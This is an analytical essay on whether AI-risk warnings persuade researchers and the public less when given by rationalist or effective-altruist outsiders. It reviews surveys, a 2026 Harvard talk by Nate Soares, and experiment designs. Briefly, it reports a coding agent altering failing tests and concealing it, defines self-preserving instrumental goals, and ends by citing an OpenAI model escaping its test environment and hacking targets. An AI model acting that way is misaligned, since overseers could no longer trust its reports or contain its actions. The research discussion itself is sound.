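However, the researchers also had complaints unrelated to who was speaking. They disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk, and they wanted empirical evidence. The insiders tended to write more technically, and some of the better-liked pieces were less forceful about extinction, whereas Carlsmith's talk had "existential risk" in its title. The ranking could therefore be explained by readers' reactions to either the arguments or the authors alone.

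Two of the ratings fit the identity explanation badly. Gates, who trained in cognitive science, gave a talk that came second for both liking and informativeness. Paul Christiano had done technical alignment research at OpenAI, but participants liked his talk about as little as Cotra's, and liked only Carlsmith's less. Neither case is decisive. Gates's talk described interviews with AI researchers, so participants were hearing their colleagues' opinions from an outsider, and some may have been polite because Gates was running the study. Christiano was a prominent member of the safety community as well as a technical researcher, and participants may have been more aware of his place in that community than of his technical work.

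Eight authors are also too few to show a pattern. Gates, Cotra and Carlsmith count as outsiders and the other five as insiders. If identity had no effect on liking, three authors drawn at random from the eight would rank as low as these three, or lower, about 21 percent of the time. Recruiting more readers would measure liking for the same eight introductions more precisely, but it would not make the authors more representative of their groups.

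The organisers also set the order of the readings, so people might have been bored or have already heard the main argument by the time they reached the later ones. Nobody asked readers whether a text had changed their opinion. Readers may like a gentle introduction because they have to accept so little, and they may remember one they disliked for weeks.

An experimenter could isolate the effect of identity by giving everyone the same technical text and changing only the author's biography, such as from a machine learning professor to a researcher at an effective altruist organisation. Adding a second text with a milder claim would show whether the biography matters more when the view is unpopular. The experimenter would need nearly 400 readers for each biography to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two.

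### A random assignment with no clear effect

Field came closer to an experiment, by assigning texts at random and asking about beliefs before and after. There were four:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of a leading AI textbook
- *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a warning mainly about other technologies
- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which describes a vivid scenario in the near future
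- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as the baseline

Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible and convincing, but no text clearly changed their beliefs more than the others. If they strongly preferred warnings from eminent insiders, his should have changed the most minds. On average, readers became slightly more concerned about catastrophic risk, but the increases were too small to distinguish from chance.

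Field suggests that people were defensive or found it hard to revise a settled worldview. The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, about 22 per text if the groups were equal. With groups this small, the effects of two texts would have to differ by nearly 0.9 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. On the question of whether people overstate catastrophic risk, that is about one point on the five-point scale. Adjusting for each person's earlier answer might reduce the necessary difference to about 0.6 standard deviations, which is still a lot to expect from less than five minutes of reading.

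A larger sample would have made the results more precise, but it would not have separated the effect of the arguments from that of the authors, because the four texts differed in both. Some of the readers' written objections concerned the arguments. One reader compared a text's reliance on rapid growth in computing to the futurist Ray Kurzweil's predictions, and another objected to its authors extrapolating "naively" from a graph. These readers might have raised the same objections if a Turing Award winner had written the text.

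Field emailed 1,090 people and estimates that 10 percent responded. Respondents may have been unusually interested in AI safety, and about 9 percent were safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship in which Field also took part. Twenty-four people left before the final part. If an alarming text drove sceptics away, the results would overstate how persuasive it was.

### What researchers say about the safety community

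Researchers' own accounts are better evidence that some of them see the safety community as a separate group. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher, told Transformer that academics used to be suspicious of it, as people are of someone trying to "recruit you to their religion". David Krueger wrote on LessWrong that some claims common on the site led more established researchers to see its users as being at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know little and are very confident.

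Both comparisons concern the speaker as well as the message. Someone who suspects religious recruitment expects the argument to be one-sided and wonders what joining would involve. Social identity theory predicts a similar reaction. But Saphra and Krueger described other people's attitudes in general terms, and neither measured how much less those people learned from a warning.

The community also looks more like an out-group because it publishes and discusses much of its work away from other researchers. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and did not want to. To join the AI Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, people must win the trust of existing members, and the moderators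 say that a job in alignment is not enough. Transformer also reports that NLP researchers have complained that newcomers studying the inner workings of language models ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods.

Some of this separation has a practical reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Most machine learning researchers now also read and post papers before peer review, so the difference from the rest of the field is smaller than it looks.

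A researcher who ignores a safety post because earlier ones repeated known results is judging the community's record, and would presumably treat any other group with that record the same way. But the effect on a careful advocate who has never repeated anyone's results is the same as prejudice, because the researcher uses the group's reputation to decide whether the advocate deserves attention. An experiment that varied the author's biography would pick up both the penalty for the group's record and the penalty from prejudice, and would need to include evidence of the author's own competence to tell them apart.

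Hobbhahn's experience as a student in Germany suggests that how a warning is given matters at least as much as the speaker's group. He had about 100 to 200 conversations about AI safety with academics, from undergraduates to senior faculty, and most were more open to the subject than he had expected. They disliked alarmism and were less likely to take him seriously if he began with extinction. They showed more interest when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a model. They tended to ignore blog posts but took papers seriously, even without peer review.

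These conversations were not a controlled comparison, because Hobbhahn chose whom to talk to and judged the results himself. People may also be polite about an idea to someone who has made a poster about it, and as a machine learning student he could pass as an insider. The professors and postdoctoral researchers he met were the most dismissive, though he spoke to only a handful of professors. He thought they might have been protecting the research fields their status depended on, or have lived through too many periods of hype. They may simply have given his views less weight because of his lower rank as a student.

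Even people who agreed with him that AI safety was a serious problem rarely changed what they worked on. Many feared they would have trouble publishing or colleagues would not take them seriously.

### Companies and universities

Insiders can also risk ridicule for giving a warning. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could improve themselves. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at leading AI companies said they discussed it regularly and that their managers encouraged this, but academics had often given it little thought. One doctoral student said that anyone who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

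This student would be a single minority, since a machine learning researcher at a university belongs to the group being addressed. The ridicule is a penalty for the view alone, and an advocate from outside the field might face it too. Without a comparison between the two cases, a visiting effective altruist who was mocked could wrongly attribute all of the mockery to being an outsider.

Fear of ridicule can also make the view seem less common than it is. Researchers judge their field's opinion partly from what colleagues say in seminars and at lunch, so if those who are worried admit it only in anonymous surveys, each may think that few others agree. An advocate could then face the resistance that a minority view meets, even in a department where half the staff privately share it. Telling the audience the results of anonymous surveys might reduce that resistance, and this would be easy to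 test.

The reported divide between companies and universities is suggestive at best. Field and colleagues did not choose their sample at random. They invited 182 people and recruited ten of the 25 interviewees through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for alignment researchers. One of them did the main coding of the interviews alone. By contrast, Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, in the larger 2024 survey, the share who were most worried about existential risk was about the same in universities and industry. However, that industry sample covered companies in general, while the interviews distinguished five at the forefront of AI.

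Company researchers might also be more concerned for reasons other than culture. Several interviewees said that people who already believed in very powerful AI were more likely to leave universities for these companies. One attributed the difference to seeing rapid progress at first hand. Sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate what their systems can do, because they need to please investors. A university researcher who suspects this may see a colleague from a company as an outsider because of their employer, despite their shared training.

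### Warnings from inside the companies

Warnings to machine learning researchers increasingly come from inside their own field. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from most of its data. He wrote on Twitter that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), his statement led others at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI to speak out.

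*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects numerical estimates from some of them. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 percent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic loss of control very soon.

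Coxon worked on making models more capable, so other machine learning researchers can hardly dismiss him as an outsider. He also gave up his job, and by Harold Kelley's augmenting principle, listeners who know this should be more inclined to think he means what he says. Hubinger and Christiano are harder to classify because they are technical researchers whose main work is alignment.

An insider can also seem to have a different kind of stake. Coxon added that the warnings were not "a marketing stunt". Transformer describes the suspicion he was answering, that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to present themselves as the responsible people to build them. Someone who works for a charity and has no shares in an AI company may be more credible on this point than an employee who has shares.

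Nobody has compared how researchers respond to these insiders and to outsiders who give the same warning. Coxon's statement had 24 million views within about two days, which shows that it attracted attention but not that it persuaded people. The survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI came two months later, but it can't show whether he changed anyone's mind because there are no answers to the same question from before September.

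### Unfamiliar arguments

A researcher may reject a warning because they have never come across the reasoning behind it. Field asked the experts about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had heard only the term. (Twenty-one percent knew it well or fairly well, though the abstract gives the impression that this is the share who had heard of it at all.) Hobbhahn found that some academics thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars.

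The experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned. Of those who knew a fair amount about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field concludes that experts may be sceptical more because they are unfamiliar with the research than because they disagree with its premises.

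The correlations behind this are weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was –0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. The safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of that correlation, since they were much less likely than the others to think that people overstate the risks. If they were also, say, 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term, their presence would create a correlation of about –0.18 even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

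The AI Impacts result also counts against the idea that unfamiliarity made researchers sceptical, though not conclusively. If it did, those who had thought little about smarter-than-human machines should have given a lower estimate of the risk than the rest, but the median was 5 percent in both groups. However, people who are unsure tend to pick round numbers, and two groups with rather different opinions can share a median. Researchers can also have thought a lot about the subject without knowing the technical arguments.

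But unlike identity, unfamiliarity explains why a technical insider such as Christiano could get a cool reception, and why Hobbhahn's listeners became more interested when he connected the warning to problems they already knew. Advocates should find a machine learning professor to speak for them if the obstacle is identity, but if it is unfamiliarity, they can explain the warning themselves, provided they learn to use the field's terms.

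The two could also reinforce each other. People who can't easily judge an argument have more reason to rely on what they know about the person making it, so a speaker's group may matter most to researchers who are hearing the case for the first time. If so, an outsider's disadvantage should shrink as the arguments become widely known. Hobbhahn found the conversations easier after about three years, but by then he was also a doctoral student with more practice, and language models had improved enough that his listeners could picture the danger themselves.

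## Nate Soares addressing an audience at Harvard in 2026

When Nate Soares warned about AI in a talk at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026, listeners who were new to the arguments changed their minds the most. We would expect this if people are sceptical of such warnings because the arguments are new to them. Few speakers have closer ties to the rationalist community than Soares. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded, and he and Yudkowsky wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

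Soares talked for 13 minutes, had a 35-minute conversation with Greg Kestin, a physics lecturer at Harvard, and then took questions. According to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026), he argued that companies grow AI systems by training them, so nobody knows what is going on inside. Training also rewards measurable stand-ins for what people want. A coding agent asked to fix a program may change the tests the program is failing, and if told not to, may do it again and hide it better. Soares called for an end to work on superintelligence, AI that is better than humans at every mental task, but said people could keep chatbots, self-driving cars and AI for medical research.

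### How the audience's answers changed

Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them gave answers to both surveys that could be matched. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment if its development continued unimpeded.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5 percent | 56.9 percent |
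| Median estimate of the risk | 50 percent | 70 percent |
| Agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority | 93 percent | 96 percent |

Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The mean rose by 6.4 points because a third of the audience raised their estimates by about 25 points each, if the upward and downward moves were the same size. The 20-point jump in the median is misleading, because a handful of changes can move the median from 50 to 70 if few people choose numbers in between.

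The changes also depended on how much people already knew. Among those who had heard little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of ten self-described experts, none raised it and two lowered it. If experts were as likely as everyone else to raise their estimate, the chance that none of the ten would do so is only about 2 percent.

The experts had probably heard Soares's arguments before, and would have had little reason to change their minds whoever repeated them. Some may also have started with estimates too high to rise much. An advocate could still take their reaction as a sign of a double handicap, since experts are the people most likely to know which community Soares belongs to. But an expert on this subject may well belong to the AI safety community too, which would make Soares an insider to them.

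Academics and other listeners did not differ significantly in how far they moved. The comparison is relevant because academics have more reason to see the head of an independent institute as an outsider, but it is too imprecise to be useful evidence. If every listener who moved did so by 25 points, the standard deviation of changes across all listeners was about 14 points. Even if the audience was split evenly between academics and others, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points either way, as large as the average change.

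### What else could have moved people

Kestin and Soares had no control group of people who answered the survey twice without hearing the talk. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* illustrates the problem. About 500 Americans estimated the risk from AI, read a short argument and estimated it again. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15 percent lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a dummy that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. It was among the worst at raising estimates, but readers rated it the third most compelling.

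The Harvard changes were much more lopsided than these, with 33 percent of people (29) going up and 7 percent (6) going down. If people had been equally likely to move in either direction, a split at least this uneven would happen about once in 9,000 tries, so random inconsistency is a poor explanation. People may still have given higher answers because they knew what Soares hoped for, although anonymity should have reduced the pressure to please him.

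The format may also have helped, because Soares could reply to objections. When the conversation turned to research on explaining how AI systems reach their conclusions, for instance, he said that it was progressing too slowly to keep up with AI. In an earlier round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument came with counterarguments that nobody answered, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them.

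About half of the audience is missing from the matched results. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across the whole audience was only about 3 points. It is also unclear how long the change lasted, because Kestin and Soares asked people again only at the end of the event, whereas the canvassing study in Miami followed voters for three months.

The event is reasonable evidence that a well-known rationalist can persuade some listeners in a favourable setting, at least for an evening. It counts against the most pessimistic view of the double handicap, that people outside the rationalist community will not listen to such a speaker at all.

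### Why the event cannot measure an identity penalty

Only Soares spoke, so there is no insider to compare him with, and the survey results cannot show whether being an outsider helped or hurt him. His talk raised the average by 6.4 points. If a machine learning professor giving the same talk would have raised it by 10, being an outsider reduced Soares's effect by 3.6 points, but the results are equally compatible with the professor raising it by only 4, in which case being an outsider added 2.4.

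Soares was also probably not a double minority in that room. The audience chose to come, and the average person there already thought the risk was about 50 percent. The median among AI researchers surveyed in 2023, who answered a somewhat different question, was 5 percent. Nearly everyone in the audience agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority. The claim in his book's title, that everyone would die, was probably still a minority view, but his general message was not. Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares*, the announcement of an event the next day, invited people to "push back" and stress-test his reasoning. An audience that came to do that might have been harder to persuade.

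Many listeners may not have known that he was a rationalist. The *Harvard Science Book Talk* announcement introduced him as MIRI's president, a former Microsoft and Google employee, and the author of many technical and semi-technical works. It also called him and Yudkowsky two of "the field's earliest researchers". It did not mention rationalism or effective altruism, so someone who read only the announcement would have taken him for a technical expert.

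The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, mistakenly placed MIRI at the University of California, Berkeley. MIRI is an independent non-profit in the city of Berkeley. The mistake shows that someone could listen to Soares closely enough to write an article about him and still think he worked at a university, though it doesn't show what the rest of the audience believed.

Soares may also have gained credibility from Harvard. Kestin has a Harvard doctorate in physics and is the university's associate director of science education, and listeners could reasonably assume that he would not share a stage with someone he considered a crank. An invitation like this might cancel an identity penalty. If so, even comparing Soares with an insider at the same event would understate the penalty he faces elsewhere.

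Soares and the event's host wrote the paper on the results, and both had an interest in the event having gone well. This is no reason to think they misreported the numbers, but an independent researcher might have added a control group or a later survey.

### The same talk with two descriptions of the speaker

A researcher could measure the penalty by adapting the experiment with two author biographies to a live talk. Everyone would hear the same speaker, but each listener would be randomly given one of two programmes, linking the speaker either to a machine learning department or to the rationalist or effective altruist community.

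Harold Kelley, who later developed the discounting principle, used this method with a live speaker. *The Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions of Persons* (Kelley, 1950) describes how he told 55 MIT students that they would have a visiting instructor and gave them a short biography of the man. Half the students read that people who knew him considered him "very warm", and the others read "rather cold". The biographies were otherwise identical, and the students did not know that there were two versions. After a twenty-minute discussion, those who had read "warm" rated him as more considerate, sociable and humorous. Fifty-six percent of them joined the discussion, against 32 percent of the others, though this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

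Kelley did not test whether the instructor persuaded anyone, but he found that an instructor's behaviour could limit the effect of the description students had read. One instructor seemed plainly proud, and students who had read that he was warm did not rate him as significantly more modest. Watching a speaker for an hour could likewise weaken what listeners assumed from a line in the programme, so a penalty found with written texts might be smaller at a live event.

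Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, measured persuasion directly with a similar design. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four policies. Some were told that an expert AI wrote it, some that a human policy expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, with a confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more. Labels may matter more when they name a group that listeners already dislike, but this result suggests planning for a small effect.

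Soares would be a poor choice of speaker because many people who come to hear him already know who he is. A less famous researcher who works in machine learning and is active in effective altruism would be better, since both descriptions would be true. Both should list the same degrees and publications, so that listeners don't take one as a sign of greater competence. A third description could leave out any affiliation. If the insider description did better than the outsider one, comparing each with the third would show whether the first had helped or the second had hurt.

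### How many listeners it would take

The number depends on how much individual answers vary. Gallegos and colleagues' confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 15 points in people's final answers after adjusting for their earlier ones. The standard deviation of the changes at Harvard was roughly 14, so 15 is a reasonable assumption.

*Statistical primer* gives the standard formula for comparing two equal groups. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference at the 5 percent significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

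n = 2 × (standard deviation)² × (1.96 + 0.842)² ÷ (difference)²

With a standard deviation of 15 points and a difference of 3, the experiment would need 2 × 225 × 7.85 ÷ 9, or about 393 people per description and 786 in all. The Harvard event produced 89 matched pairs of answers, so this would take about nine events of that size. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 1,400 people in all.

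A difference of 3 points would be nearly half the average change at Harvard. Detecting a difference of 1.5 points would take four times as many people, about 3,140. To test whether the penalties compound, the researcher could add a second talk with a milder claim. This would also take about 3,140 people if the description mattered 3 points more for the extreme claim than for the milder one.

Asking for people's opinions before the talk as well as after it greatly reduces the number of participants needed. If the researcher asked only afterwards, and the answers were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 30 points and the basic experiment would again need about 3,140 people. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, recommend measuring opinions more than once for this reason. However, people may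 stick to an answer they have already given. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, which covers 13,163 American adults, reports that effects were consistently somewhat smaller when researchers asked beforehand. A researcher who designs an experiment to detect an effect of exactly 3 points should therefore recruit some extra people.

These numbers also depend on people in the same room receiving different descriptions, as Kelley's students did. Having the host read one description aloud would be simpler, but everyone at an event would then share an introduction, questions and mood. If only 2 percent of the variation in answers came from differences between events, the researcher would need about 25 events instead of nine, with 89 usable answers from each. Handing out different printed programmes avoids this, provided the host doesn't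 mention the speaker's affiliation and people don't compare their copies.

An online experiment with a recording of the talk would be cheaper and could include people who would never go to a lecture about extinction. It would lose the live conversation, which may have helped persuade people at Harvard. But it would make it much easier to recruit an audience that starts out unconvinced, which is necessary for the speaker to be a double minority.

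## A general public that mostly does not know the group

Outside universities like Harvard, most listeners would not know what it meant if a programme described a speaker as an effective altruist. The think tank Rethink Priorities asked roughly 5,600 American adults about the movement in its Pulse survey between February and April 2025. Twelve percent said they had heard of effective altruism, but only 1 to 2 percent showed any real knowledge of it.

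### How an invented term exposed false claims

Respondents chose the terms they had heard of from a list that included some made-up ones. Eight percent claimed to have heard of one of the made-up terms, "globally neutral advocacy", presumably because they recognised the separate words. Only 5 percent claimed to have heard of "longtermism", a real term that many effective altruists use for giving priority to the long-term future.

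People who chose effective altruism then had to say whether they understood at least the basics and, if so, explain it. The stricter of two tests required a clear reference to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to people or scandals connected with the movement. Definitions copied from the internet did not count. By this test, fewer than 1 percent of adults knew of the movement. A looser test also accepted vaguer references to the same ideas, and by that test the figure was 1 to 2 percent.

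These tests may miss people who have come across the name but can't explain it. If people falsely claimed to have heard of effective altruism as often as they did for the invented term, only about 4 percent of adults had encountered the name.

The movement's leading figures are no better known. People claimed to have heard of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom about as often as of a made-up name. But 20 percent claimed to have heard of Sam Bankman-Fried, who publicly promoted effective altruism and ran FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. Some listeners might therefore distrust a speaker with links to Bankman-Fried even if they have never heard of the movement.

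Awareness was higher among people with more education and higher incomes, and men were two to three times as likely as women to know of the movement. Among people who had been to university, those from several elite institutions were more likely to know of it. Journalists and political staff are more likely than the average voter to have this kind of background. An advocate could therefore face an identity penalty from a reporter but not from the reporter's readers.

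These figures may be out of date. Rethink Priorities planned another wave of Pulse for later in 2025 but does not appear to have published one. Awareness had not reliably changed since 2024, but the movement's political opponents have since tried to make its name better known.

### What people think of the movement

Among people who knew of effective altruism, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively. This group was only about 56 to 112 respondents (1 to 2 percent of 5,600), so the margin of error on the positive share is roughly 9 to 12 points. In the previous wave, *Pulse 2024* reported that 51 percent of those who passed the stricter test were positive and 38 percent negative. Rethink Priorities found no reliable difference between the two waves.

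People who had also heard of FTX liked the movement less. Among respondents who passed the stricter test, those who had heard of FTX rated it 4.4 and the rest rated it 5.6. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, the first rating is nearly neutral and the second is fairly positive. The scandal may have caused this gap, but people who know about a failed cryptocurrency exchange may also follow the news more closely and have read other criticisms of the movement. To isolate the scandal's effect, a researcher could tell a random half of respondents about Bankman-Fried's connection to effective altruism.

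Rethink Priorities also gave a short description of the movement to people who had not heard of it. Fifty-seven percent responded positively, 36 percent neutrally and 7 percent negatively. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans (67 percent positive compared with 50 percent), though few people in either party disliked the idea.

The description was mostly about using evidence to compare charities, and mentioned AI only at the end, as an example of a risk to the long-term future. Someone who likes the idea of comparing charities may feel differently about a member of the movement who tells them that AI could kill everyone. The responses show that most people find the basic idea inoffensive, but they are weak evidence of how much people would trust such a speaker.

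Rethink Priorities, which ran the survey, also has ties to the movement. It lists "building effective altruism" among its areas of work. According to Rethink Priorities' *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs*, the Centre for Effective Altruism uses its models of how movements grow, and Open Philanthropy supported its surveys on public attitudes to AI. An organisation with these ties might want the movement to look well known and well liked, so its finding that hardly anyone knows of the movement is more believable. Respondents' reactions to the description of the movement deserve more caution, because Rethink Priorities wrote the description.

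### What an unknown label can and cannot do

In a typical audience of 1,000 American adults, at most about 20 would know what effective altruism is, and five or six of them would dislike it. Even if the label made each of those five or six people move 6 points less towards the speaker's position, the average shift across the whole audience would fall by only about 0.03 points.

Even to people who don't know the group, the word "altruist" might make a speaker sound kind or self-satisfied. But they would be reacting to the name, not to what effective altruists have said or done.

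Listeners can also sense that a speaker is different without being able to name the speaker's group. Few have heard the word "longtermism", so a speaker who uses it may come across as an outsider. Working in technology may have a similar effect, since 85 percent of the American adults YouGov (2026) surveyed in the spring had never worked in the industry. Whether listeners feel that a speaker resembles them may matter more than the group's label, as in Martin's experiments with artificial groups.

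Class and place could also mark a speaker as an outsider. In a five-country survey by the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, optimism about AI was concentrated among men and the better-off, while women and people on lower incomes were more concerned about its harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use this survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that campaigners should focus on everyday harms. The survey also suggests that a highly paid speaker from San Francisco who warns poorer listeners about AI may differ from them in class but share their view, in which case the speaker would not be a double minority.

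There is little evidence on whether these differences reduce persuasion. Broockman and colleagues tested race, gender and age in their canvassing studies, but not occupation or class. People who work in technology also don't seem to have unusual opinions about catastrophe. In March 2026, YouGov found that 41 percent of Americans were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 43 percent of those who had ever worked in the industry.

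Rethink Priorities found that women worried about AI more than men did, even though many of the best-known people warning about it, such as Yudkowsky and Soares, are men. This counts against a large penalty for men warning women, but women might worry even more if they heard the same warnings from women.

### Which warnings are still minority views

The table separates general worry about AI, support for making AI risk a priority, and belief that a catastrophe is likely. All the polls are American and from 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults, and *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) covers 3,008 registered voters. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. The others are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age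 Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and an Associated Press-NORC poll described in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

| Type of view | Claim | Share who agree | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worry | AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years will be negative | 39 percent (18 percent say positive) | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July |
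| Worry | I am very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73 percent | Quinnipiac University Poll, September |
| Priority | It is extremely or very important that the government keeps AI under human control | About 80 percent | Ortutay and Sanders, October |
| Priority | AI is one of my two most important issues | 6 percent | Jain, May–June |
| Likelihood | There is at least a moderate risk that AI will eventually destroy humanity | 63 percent | The Express Tribune, September |
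| Likelihood | That risk is significant or almost certain | 37 percent | The Express Tribune, September |
| Likelihood | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 percent | Jain, May–June |

Most of the public therefore agrees with a speaker who says only that AI could threaten human survival. But people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, or agree that it is dangerous without thinking about it much. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities found that 56 percent of Americans worried about AI only a little or not at all. Yet their average agreement with a statement that AI poses severe dangers was 1.2 on a scale from –3 to +3.

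Nearly everyone in Soares's Harvard audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. No poll from 2026 appears to have asked the general public about that statement. The question about keeping AI under human control comes closest, but someone could agree with it because they want a human to decide on loans or medical treatment.

People can also want the government to act on a problem while caring more about other problems. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction was likely, but 25 percent of all voters thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent, then, expected extinction and ranked AI in their top two. So an advocate who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and that little else matters as much, holds a far less common view than the polls on concern suggest.

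The share of people who think a catastrophe is likely depends heavily on how the poll question is worded. In a poll from autumn 2025 described by Android Central, 53 percent of Americans thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would "destroy humanity", about twice the share in Jain's poll who expected extinction. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilisation, or the loss of what makes us human. A speaker who predicts literal extinction is probably still in the minority, but that minority is much larger than the one in Martin's school experiments, whose proposal supposedly had the support of less than 10 percent of the population.

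In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The Zeitgeist may therefore favour an advocate more among liberals than among conservatives.

Some of the concern in the autumn may have been a reaction to the news. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described warnings from Anthropic insiders days before the Politico poll. Jain's earlier poll used a different question, so we cannot tell from the two polls how much opinion changed between them.

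Many conservatives see a risk from AI. In the Politico poll, 60 percent of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, compared with 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters. The gap is wider on stronger claims. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. A technology worker from California who tells Republicans that the risks are very serious could well be a double minority, even if nobody in the audience has heard of effective altruism.

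### Whom the public trusts on AI

If an AI scientist spoke instead of an effective altruist, the public still might not see the speaker as one of their own. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* describes a *PNAS Nexus* study by Dror Walter and colleagues, who surveyed thousands of Americans between 2023 and 2025. AI scientists scored 2.97 for trustworthiness and 2.67 for sharing the public's values, while climate scientists scored 3.62 and 3.31. Machine learning researchers may see a professor in their field as an insider, but many other people apparently doubt that AI scientists share their values.

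The largest complaint was that AI research has harmful unintended consequences. On this measure AI scientists scored 2.33 out of 5 in 2025, while climate scientists had scored 2.99. A warning from an AI scientist could therefore be more convincing, because it matches what people already suspect and the scientist is criticising their own field. Walter and colleagues asked about AI scientists in general, so their results don't show how people respond to the ones who give warnings.

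Political ideology explained only 2 to 7 percent of the variation in views of AI scientists, compared with 31 percent for climate scientists. So at the time of the surveys, conservatives had little political reason to distrust AI scientists in particular. This may have changed, since polls in September 2026, after the surveys ended, showed partisan differences.

Where an AI researcher works also matters. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults and found that university AI researchers were among the most trusted sources of guidance on AI safety. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Researchers at non-profits also did well, which is encouraging for effective altruists who work at them. One in five respondents trusted nobody. These results are compatible with the *PNAS Nexus* study because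 people can trust AI researchers less than climate scientists and still prefer them to other sources of advice about AI.

Leaders of AI companies have a worse reputation. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them. Yet in the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed their own warnings, and only 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing. People can distrust executives in general and still think they are sincere when they seem to be speaking against their commercial interests. But people may still not accept the warning, because a sincere executive can be wrong.

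Focus groups from the summer of 2026 suggest that the same speakers can persuade one political side and not the other. Participants turned dials to record their reactions as they listened to messages about AI. Engagious, which ran the groups, reports in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) that warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. When Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of a real incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked targets including the AI company Hugging Face, the message was much more persuasive.

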